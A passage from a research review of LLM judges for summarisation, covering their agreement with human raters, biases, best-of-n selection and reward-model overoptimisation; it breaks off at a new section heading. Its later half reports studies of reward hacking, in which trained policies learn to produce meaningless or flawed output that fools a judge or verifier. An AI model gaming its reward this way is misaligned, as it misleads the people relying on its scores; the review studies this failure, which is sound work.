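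The instructions may have caused part of this failure, because they told the judges to look for formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency ratings from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. The best classifier reached an alpha of about 0.6. The classifiers had the advantage of training on expert ratings, but fitting the judges' own scores to expert ratings closed only part of the gap. The activations therefore contained information about fluency that the judges' scores did not reflect.

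*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests the same five-point rating on scales numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7, and finds that the numbering affects how well judges match people.

### Contradictions and margins of error

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested whether judges contradict themselves by preferring summary A to B, B to C, and C to A. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compared every pair of eight summaries for each of 30 SummEval articles. On coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed such a cycle, compared with 25% for random verdicts. But eight summaries contain 56 groups of three, so between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. On fluency, one judge produced cycles in two-thirds of the articles. Some cycles are natural when summaries are almost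 equally good, but they leave a developer without a clear best draft.

Gupta and Kumar also turned each judge score from 1 to 5 into a range that should contain the experts' average rating, rounded to a whole number, at least 90% of the time. They used half of the summaries to find how far a judge's scores usually were from the experts', then extended each score in the other half by that distance in both directions. If the distance is 1, a score of 3 becomes a range from 2 to 4. On average, the ranges covered about three of the five possible ratings for relevance, but nearly all five for fluency and consistency, which makes them almost useless to a developer for those two qualities.

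The paper recommends sending summaries with wide ranges to a human, but its method doesn't support this. For a given judge and dimension, the method uses the same distance on either side of the score for every summary, so the width of the range depends only on the score. With a distance of 2, a score of 3 gives a range of 1 to 5, while a score of 5 gives a range of 3 to 5 because the scale stops at 5. A wide range therefore indicates a score near the middle of the scale, not a summary that is hard to judge. A judge that ranked every summary correctly but scored them all two points too low would also get wide ranges.

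Gupta and Kumar conclude that the dimension affects reliability more than the choice of judge, but their rankings show that the judge can also matter a lot. When they ranked the eight summarisers by how many coherence comparisons each had won, three judges' rankings agreed with the experts' at a tau of 0.57 to 0.71, but Mistral Small's reached only 0.07. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also found that the rate of cycles on SummEval varied widely between judges.

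### Simple measures against LLM judges

On some tasks, a measure that takes much less compute than an LLM judge agrees well with readers. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, which are single sentences that a language model writes from a hotel's description to attract travellers. About 20 people checked each of 120 highlights for errors, and the human score was the share who found one. The overlap between a highlight's words and the description's had a correlation of 0.63 with people's judgments. The best result, 0.67, came from a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. An older model of the same type reached 0.08.

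Word overlap suits this task because accurate highlights tend to reuse the hotel's own terms, while invented details, such as a view of the Hudson River, do not. But as with ROUGE, a highlight that reverses the original meaning can still score well.

Schmidtová and colleagues concluded that LLM judges were unreliable here, but they gave the judges a harder task. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma 3 had to mark the exact words that were wrong in a separate set of 496 highlights. In the highlights of longer descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 passages, while two groups of crowd workers marked 176 and 154. GPT-4o also often gave nonsensical reasons. The few marks that o3-mini made were accurate, but it missed most of the errors.

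The crowd workers were a poor standard for comparison. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and the company's own experts found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the passages the workers had marked. For the shorter descriptions, the two groups of workers scored about 0.28 against each other on F1, a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.27 against one group and 0.29 against the other, so it roughly equalled the human baseline on these descriptions, although the paper states that no model reached it. The experiment is good evidence for trying word overlap first on a task like this, but much weaker evidence for ranking it above an LLM judge.

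### What a correlation hides

Suppose that two summaries of one article deserve 0.8 and 0.9, and two summaries of another article deserve 0.2 and 0.3. A judge gives the first pair 0.9 and 0.8, and the second pair 0.3 and 0.2. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the correct ones, yet it scores the worse summary higher in both pairs. The correlation is high because the judge is right about which article has the better summaries, but that doesn't help a developer choose between two summaries of the same article.

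*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the size of this problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The texts were replies to users rather than summaries. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100, and the study used a reference score included in the data as a stand-in for each reply's true quality.

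Across all the replies, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between replies to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

To see what this meant for best-of-n, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best replies − quality of random picks)

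GPT-5 picked the best of four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Its recovery was 21%, meaning its picks closed 21% of the gap in average worth between a random pick and the best reply. For example, if four replies were worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick would be worth 0.74 on average, and a judge whose picks averaged 0.82 would have a recovery of about 50%.

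Much of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in 67% of pairs. When its scores differed, it rated the better reply higher 68% of the time. Most of the variation in scores (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference) was between prompts, so the overall correlation mainly reflected agreement about which prompts had received good replies.

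Asking GPT-5 directly which of two replies was better, instead of having it score each one, cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. Among pairs that had tied on score although the reference preferred one reply, GPT-5 now chose that reply 78.5% of the time, so it could distinguish many replies it had scored equally. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad reply, which raised the overall result somewhat.

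The benefit of direct comparison was less certain with four replies. Comparing only some of the pairs raised recovery from 21% to 51%. But in a stricter test that compared every pair and counted the text the judge had to process, direct comparison did worse than scoring each reply separately.

Landesberg then ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all replies | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
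|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge's scores correlated less with the reference scores within a prompt than overall, though GPT-5.2 was still good enough to be useful for selection. The differences between judges should be read with more caution, because Landesberg doesn't describe the reference scores as human ratings. If a language model produced them, a judge from the same family would have an unfair advantage. That would not affect the arithmetic that separates the within-prompt correlation from the overall one.

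Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't fix the problem. When Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores with a curve that preserved their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so fitting them more closely to the reference scale doesn't change which reply it picks.

The choice of test texts can also make a judge look better than it is. Adding a deliberately bad reply to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at separating the original four. The terrible mT5 summaries in MSumBench could have a similar effect. A developer who samples several drafts from one good model, however, has to choose among fairly similar texts. Landesberg tried this in a pilot with 24 prompts, using GPT-5.2's scores as the reference, and found an overall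 correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2%. The pilot is too small to give a precise figure, but of all the tests it comes closest to how developers use best-of-n.

Older judges have the same weakness when they compare summarisers. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgments using only pairs of summarisers whose scores differed by the small amounts that researchers commonly see. Their best estimate was near 0.

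### A preference for machine-written text

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many summaries, but a consistent preference for one kind of text does not. Liu, Iter and colleagues found signs that G-Eval, running on GPT-4, prefers summaries by GPT-3.5 to those by human writers. They used news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and grouped them by whether human raters had preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or rated the two equally. G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, even where raters preferred the writers'. The writers' summaries did score higher in that group than in the group where raters preferred GPT-3.5's, so G-Eval's scores partly followed human preferences. Liu, Iter and colleagues suggested that a model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when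 it judges.

A narrower bias is self-preference, in which a model favours its own writing. Min and colleagues compared the score each judge gave its own summaries with the average score the other judges gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. Self-preference is therefore not universal, and a developer has to check each model for it. One weakness of the comparison is that a judge that is strict with every summary would also rate its own lower than the other judges did.

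Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested whether judges' preference for machine text depends on how closely it resembles a human summary. They collected 6,744 machine-written summaries of news and how-to articles, and more than 94,000 verdicts from nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each judge read an article with a human summary and a machine summary and named the better one. Every pair appeared in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. The researchers measured resemblance by averaging two versions of ROUGE and two of BLEU, another score that counts shared runs of words. They also had models reword some of the human summaries to get machine texts with high overlap.

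The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. Every judge except the smallest preferred the machine summary more strongly when it overlapped less with the human one. Judges also preferred summaries by a model with only a billion parameters, so they didn't favor only their own writing or that of strong models. When the two summaries shared many phrases, the judges more often chose by position, picking the first summary or the last one even when the order was swapped.

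Fang and colleagues call this overlap bias, but they had no human verdicts on the same pairs. Half of the data came from CNN/DailyMail, and the SummEval experts had found that dataset's human summaries weak on coherence, so the machine summary may have been better in many of the pairs. The high-overlap summaries were also often rewordings of the human ones, which left a judge fewer differences to base a choice on. The experiment shows a consistent pattern in small judges' verdicts, but not how often those verdicts were wrong.

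Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite preference in stronger judges. They compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five datasets, which included science news, very long documents, videos and European legal texts in many languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary on four dimensions and ranked the six versions without knowing who had written them. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases.

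The same five models then acted as judges. To limit self-preference, the researchers left out each model's ranking of its own summaries and averaged the rankings from the other four. The human summaries won 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than when crowd workers judged. This method doesn't correct for a general preference for machine text, but if the remaining judges had strongly favoured it, they would have ranked the human summaries lower.

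The judges and the crowd workers also agreed on the relative strengths of the human and model summaries. Both rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness. The crowd workers rated GPT and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence on a five-point scale, and the judges rated several models as equal to or slightly better than people on coherence or conciseness. A judge that produces one overall score could therefore favour smooth machine prose by giving coherence too much weight, even if it agreed with readers on each dimension.

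These results are averages over many documents, so they don't show that the judges agreed with people about individual summaries. They do show that not all LLM judges have a fixed preference for machine text. The judges were much larger than those Fang and colleagues used, the human summaries came from different sources, and the prompts asked for ratings on each dimension as well as a ranking. Any of these differences could explain why the two studies disagree.

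### Length

Length bias is hard to isolate because longer summaries often contain more of what readers want. Stiennon and colleagues addressed this by looking at edits that made a summary both shorter and better. Fang and colleagues, who cite earlier evidence that LLM judges favour longer answers, removed most of the problem by using only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asking the models for summaries of about 100 words.

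In Landesberg's data, length was useful for predicting how good a reply would be in general but unreliable for deciding between two replies to the same prompt. When he added reply length to the information used to adjust the judges' scores, the overall correlation with the reference rose by 38% on average. Recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points, because the adjustment broke ties that would otherwise have been settled at random. But among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

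Scoring each quality of a summary separately makes the effect of length easier to interpret. A longer summary should often be more complete, so a judge may be right to give it a higher completeness score. If padding also raises the coherence or faithfulness scores, the judge is probably rewarding length itself.

### When readers disagree with one another

An LLM judge's agreement with people can be low because the people disagree among themselves. In the data that Liu, Iter and colleagues used to compare G-Eval's scores for human and GPT-3.5 summaries, the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, barely above chance, so no judge could closely match their ratings.

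A standard result in statistics gives a rough limit. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ, and their errors are independent and equally large, a judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of √ρ with either rater. Treating the alpha of 0.07 as that correlation gives √0.07, or 0.26. Averaging several raters cancels some of their errors and raises the limit to

√(kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

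for k raters. With three raters and the same ρ, this comes to 0.43. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 on such data could be close to perfect.

The limit is much higher in MSumBench. For English summaries, the three raters' alpha for factual errors was 0.55, which gives a limit of about 0.89. The judges' correlations on faithfulness ranged from 0.55 to 0.67, so disagreement among the raters explains only a small part of the shortfall. The true limit may be somewhat lower, because the raters had all read the same machine-written arguments and may have shared mistakes.

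Because raters agreed so little, the articles in the G-Eval experiment where they preferred the human summary are not very different from a random selection. If GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better on average, an accurate judge would score them higher in all three groups. But Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues report that raters in the original study found the two kinds of summary broadly comparable. Random disagreement would not favour one kind over the other, so G-Eval's consistent preference still looks like a bias, though the experiment is too noisy to measure its size.

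The choice of readers can change the measured agreement as much as the choice of judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters rate the SummEval summaries. They estimated each summary's quality separately from the model ratings and the human ratings, adjusting for how strict each rater was and how hard it was to score well on each dimension. For the same ratings from the seven largest judges, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.41 when the human ratings came from both crowd workers and experts, and 0.69 when they came from the experts alone.

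Where people do agree with each other, an LLM judge can agree with them almost as well. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates systems that write surveys of research papers, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between the judge and people and 0.70 between one person and another. Kappa is another measure of agreement that allows for chance. Replacing one member of the human panel with the judge lowered the panel's overall agreement only from 0.66 to 0.64, while replacing that person with random ratings lowered it to 0.25.

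Similar levels of agreement can hide different mistakes. Cong and colleagues measured how far each summary's ratings on each dimension fell from their statistical model's predictions. Large gaps mark cases that raters found hard to score consistently. The gaps for people and for LLM judges were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09, which was the same when the researchers compared only the experts with the larger judges. On the consistency dimension, 75% of cases counted as hard for LLM judges and 51% for people. On coherence, it was 35% for judges and 57% for people, so LLM judges can give steady coherence scores to summaries that divide human readers.

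## How optimisation finds a judge's errors

Suppose 2% of a model's drafts have a flaw that makes the judge score them above every sound draft. A developer who takes a single draft gets a flawed one 2% of the time. A developer who samples 16 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a flawed draft whenever any of the 16 has the flaw, which happens 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). With 100 drafts, the figure rises to 87%, even though the model and the judge are the same.

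The flaw would barely show in an ordinary test of the judge. If the judge errs only on pairs with one flawed and one sound draft, it is wrong on about 4% of random pairs. Yet the same judge would pick a flawed draft 87% of the time when choosing the best of a hundred.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, the ideal end point, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use in their analysis, is

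π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose every flawed draft scores exactly one point more than every sound draft. Training then multiplies the odds of a flawed draft by e^(1/β). With β at 0.25, that is a factor of 55, and the share of flawed drafts goes from 2% to 53%. With β at 0.125, it reaches 98%.

The same formula explains why errors among the highest-scoring texts do the most damage. If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top tenth of its drafts supplies 15% of the trained policy's output when β is 1, and 63% when β is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a judge that ranks the best texts in reverse order still gives acceptable results under light optimisation, but that the results collapse under stronger optimisation. A judge that ranks only the best tenth correctly does nearly as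 well as a perfect one once optimisation is moderately strong. Their analysis assumes that texts of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out some failures of real judges, such as a bias towards padding.

### Where the errors come from

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace these errors to the judge's training examples. They identify three causes and demonstrate each with Sudoku, because a simple rule can check whether a finished grid is valid. The policy receives 36 to 80 of the 81 numbers and fills in the rest. The judge is a classifier trained on valid and invalid grids, and its score is the estimated probability that the finished grid is valid.

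Mistaken labels can create a false pattern, which Pang and colleagues call a noise-induced spurious correlation. They built a training set of a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones, all ending in 7, and no other grid in the set ended in 7. The judge trained on this set was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7. The average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. The 500 bad labels did far less harm as examples to copy. A model that imitated the grids labelled valid, mistakes included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

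Training data can also contain false patterns when every label is right. In a second set of grids, 99.9% of the invalid ones repeated a number in the bottom row, so a judge could do well by checking mostly that row. The judge's test accuracy was 99.9%. Early in training, the policy mostly wrote grids with no repeat in the bottom row. About 93% of these were invalid, and the invalid ones earned an average reward of 0.98.

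A spurious correlation also arose naturally in real data. Pang and colleagues trained a judge on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, and used it to score translations word by word. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of the ellipses, so the judge gave ellipses nearly full marks. By the end of training against this judge, more than three quarters of the policy's translations contained an ellipsis. The word-overlap score BLEU was 23.1 for the ordinary translation model and never rose above 21.0 for the trained policies. In other runs, other words took the place of the ellipsis. The researchers suspect that banning particular words would only lead the policy to new ones, some of them harder to spot.

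The last cause is covariate shift, in which the policy starts to write texts unlike any in the judge's training data. For this test, every grid the judge was trained on ended in 1. The judge accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in other numbers. The trained policy again earned rewards above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

A summariser failed in the same way. It had to write one summary that was faithful to every article in a group, and its reward came from a faithfulness classifier with 79% accuracy. No summary in the classifier's training data was shorter than seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the summariser was trained on this reward, more than 90% of its summaries were two tokens or fewer. As with FineSurE's full marks for unusable output, one can argue that the classifier was right about faithfulness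 and that the developer should have rewarded other qualities too.

BLEURT, the judge fitted to human ratings of translations, had a similar gap. Only 0.02% of the translations in its training data were very repetitive, meaning that over 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. BLEURT scored very repetitive translations of long passages 42.7 on average, and ordinary ones 42.3. A policy trained on BLEURT raised its score on test translations from 63.9 to 65.5, while its translations of long passages became steadily more repetitive.

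These experiments show how bad the problem can get, not how often it occurs. Pang and colleagues planted the Sudoku flaws themselves. They also chose the penalty strength that gave the highest judge score, which is the wrong measure to tune on if the judge is faulty. In the long translations, however, repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty.

### How quality rises and then falls

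The standard account of what happens as optimisation continues is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Collecting enough quality ratings from people would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human readers and called it the gold model. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each small judge, using the gold model only to measure the result. The small judge's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimisation.

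Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the texts the optimised policy writes. It is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy moves away from the original. Writing d for its square root, and a and b for constants that depend on the judge and the method, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b d)

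reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constant a determines how quickly quality improves at first, and b determines how quickly the judge's errors cancel that improvement. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Going far past the peak by sampling drafts takes a lot of compute. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at about 150 drafts, but a developer would have to sample about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training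 steps.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it accurately predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Random error alone would not usually make quality fall. Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A text that scores s points above average will then be better than average by

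s × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If quality and noise have equal variance, a text that scores two points above average is on average one point better. The score overstates the improvement, but higher-scoring texts are still better on average. For quality to fall, the noise must include rare, very large errors, as in the example with 2% flawed drafts, or the judge must become less reliable on the texts that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues thought the change in the texts was mainly responsible. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the judge's training data, and the judge would keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

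Larger judges, and judges fitted to more comparisons, withstood optimisation better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than guessing. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty slowed training but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Its effect was therefore similar to stopping training early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

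*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The problem is therefore not limited to one bias or one training method.

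Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it. The best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the judge and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimisation mostly adds risk. Doubling the number of comparisons raises log M by only 0.69, so even a lot of new data justifies only slightly more optimisation.

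In the experiment, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the verdicts. For the smallest judge, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, so reinforcement learning might give different results.

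### Why an accurate judge can still be easy to hack

A more accurate judge can be worse to train on than a less accurate one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers, which are judges that decide whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one. On answers that a rule-based check had not accepted, fine-tuning a small language model for this job raised its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

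Huang and colleagues then used each version of the verifier, original and fine-tuned, to help train a policy. After about 450 rounds with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped while the true rate of correct answers dropped steeply, because the policy had begun to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. This did not happen with the original, less accurate version, although it also accepted many meaningless answers when they tested it directly. A developer could not have predicted from the original's accuracy or known weaknesses that training with it would avoid this failure.

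Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that such tests leave out the policy. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. They define the exposure of a pattern as

exposure = how often the starting policy produces it × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

To estimate how many responses a judge will wrongly reward for a given pattern in each training step, multiply the number of responses per step by the share that contain the pattern and the rate at which it fools the judge. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 20% of the time receives about two wrong rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time receives about 0.7. The policy would be more likely to exploit the first pattern, even though the second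 is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against seven judges of mathematical answers, using 14 kinds of response that contained no real solution. The policy produced only 19 of these in 174,760 responses by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates between runs so that the rate for each kind did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

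The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one that fooled the judge most often in 6 of those 12 runs, and the one the policy had produced most often in 2. The judge's accuracy was a poor guide to exploitation, and in the runs where Lyu and colleagues compared these predictors, the policy was, if anything, more likely to exploit the more accurate judges. The judges included two versions of the verifier from Huang and colleagues. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one of three, as their exposures predicted.

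Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take hold. This happened after the pattern had collected a few hundred rewards, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time it took. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 rewards per step took hold. Without the added examples, exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all these responses.

In six further runs, the researchers added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, chosen so that the policy produced one more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The pattern with the higher exposure became the first hack in all six runs. The prediction applies only to the first hack. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later overtook it.

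Hard problems were essential. Policies exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with the added examples, and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it. In a group of eight in which the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response has an advantage of

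√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 65% of responses to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted response an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A worthless answer that the judge accepts is therefore reinforced much more strongly when most honest attempts fail.

### Stronger judges and the depth of hacking

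In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied how far hacking goes once it starts. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on primary-school word problems. The judges were language models with no special training as judges. They were given each problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. Before training the policies, Wang measured each judge's strength by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

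The depth of hacking is the share of the judge's remaining resistance that training removes:

(false-positive rate now − rate at the start) ÷ (1 − rate at the start).

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at the start and 60% later, the depth is 0.5. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Depth in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
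|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |

Across 12 policy-judge pairings, stronger judges were hacked less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge was hacked less deeply. Depth also varied by family, from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

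No pairing of judge and policy raised average accuracy on the test problems by more than four percentage points at any stage, although the judges accepted more and more of the answers. There was no clear rise before the fall, unlike in Gao and colleagues' curves, perhaps because the judges already accepted many wrong solutions at the start. As a control, Wang trained both policies with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with this reward, but it ended at 32% accuracy, which suggests that the judges caused the steep falls in the table.

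An alternative theory is that hacking depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. Wang compared judge-policy pairings for which the two theories make different predictions. In one comparison, the pairing with the larger gap reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap theory predicts, but twelve pairings were too few to distinguish the theories statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the models they score.

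A judge's strength predicted the depth of hacking here, while accuracy was a poor guide for Lyu and colleagues, probably because the two experiments produced different kinds of hack. Wang's policies mostly wrote fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Wrong solutions like these are common from the start, so a test on the policy's own answers measures how well the judge detects them. The meaningless responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiment are so rare at first that such a test would include almost none of them.

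### From mathematics to prose

Lyu and colleagues and Wang both tested judges of mathematics, where a rule can count every wrong acceptance. Errors in judging prose are a matter of degree. For example, a judge might give a padded summary 4.3 when readers would give it 4.0. To calculate exposure for a summary judge, a developer would have to replace the false-positive rate with the amount by which the judge overrates a feature, and would need human readers to measure it. Neither experiment tested this version of the calculation.

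The features of prose that a policy could exploit are also much more common at the start of training. Almost every model sometimes writes a summary that is too long or too confident, so training can reinforce these habits from the first step without planted examples. They are also harder to recognise as hacks, because extra length is sometimes an improvement.

GRPO may amplify a judge's small errors. Suppose seven of eight summaries score 4.0 and the other scores 4.1 because of a phrase the judge overrates. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that summary an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if the others had scored 1.0. When a policy's drafts are about equally good, a small bias in the judge can determine which one training reinforces. This effect follows from the formula, and a developer can avoid it by leaving out the division.

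How often a policy produces a pattern probably matters for text-quality judges too. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in judges of open-ended answers. They suggest that the policy never exploited two of the biases because it rarely wrote the text those biases favoured. Measuring this frequency would still miss hacks that involve no mistake by the judge. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a policy can neglect qualities that the rubric leaves out.

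Experiments on creative writing give more direct evidence that an accurate judge of prose can be a poor one to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit votes for short stories and used it as the measure of quality. They then trained smaller judges to predict its verdicts, some directly and others after reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but the direct judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

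Some details differ from Gao and colleagues' results. With reasoning judges, the largest policy reached its best rating at about step 130, much earlier than the smaller ones. With a direct judge, weakening the penalty raised ratings from both the large judge and the training judge, so it did not cause overoptimisation within the length of those runs. Larger judges generally gave better results, even when they were already larger than the policy.

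The large judge may have favoured the policies trained on direct judges, because it also gave its verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained on a direct judge in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained on a direct judge began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories for a single prompt cannot detect this repetition across prompts.

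## What happened when summarisers were trained on summarisation metrics

Training a summariser on a metric has produced better summaries for readers in some experiments and strings of broken sentences in others. The same metric has sometimes led to both results, depending on how strongly researchers optimised for it and what other limits they put on the text.

### ROUGE as the reward

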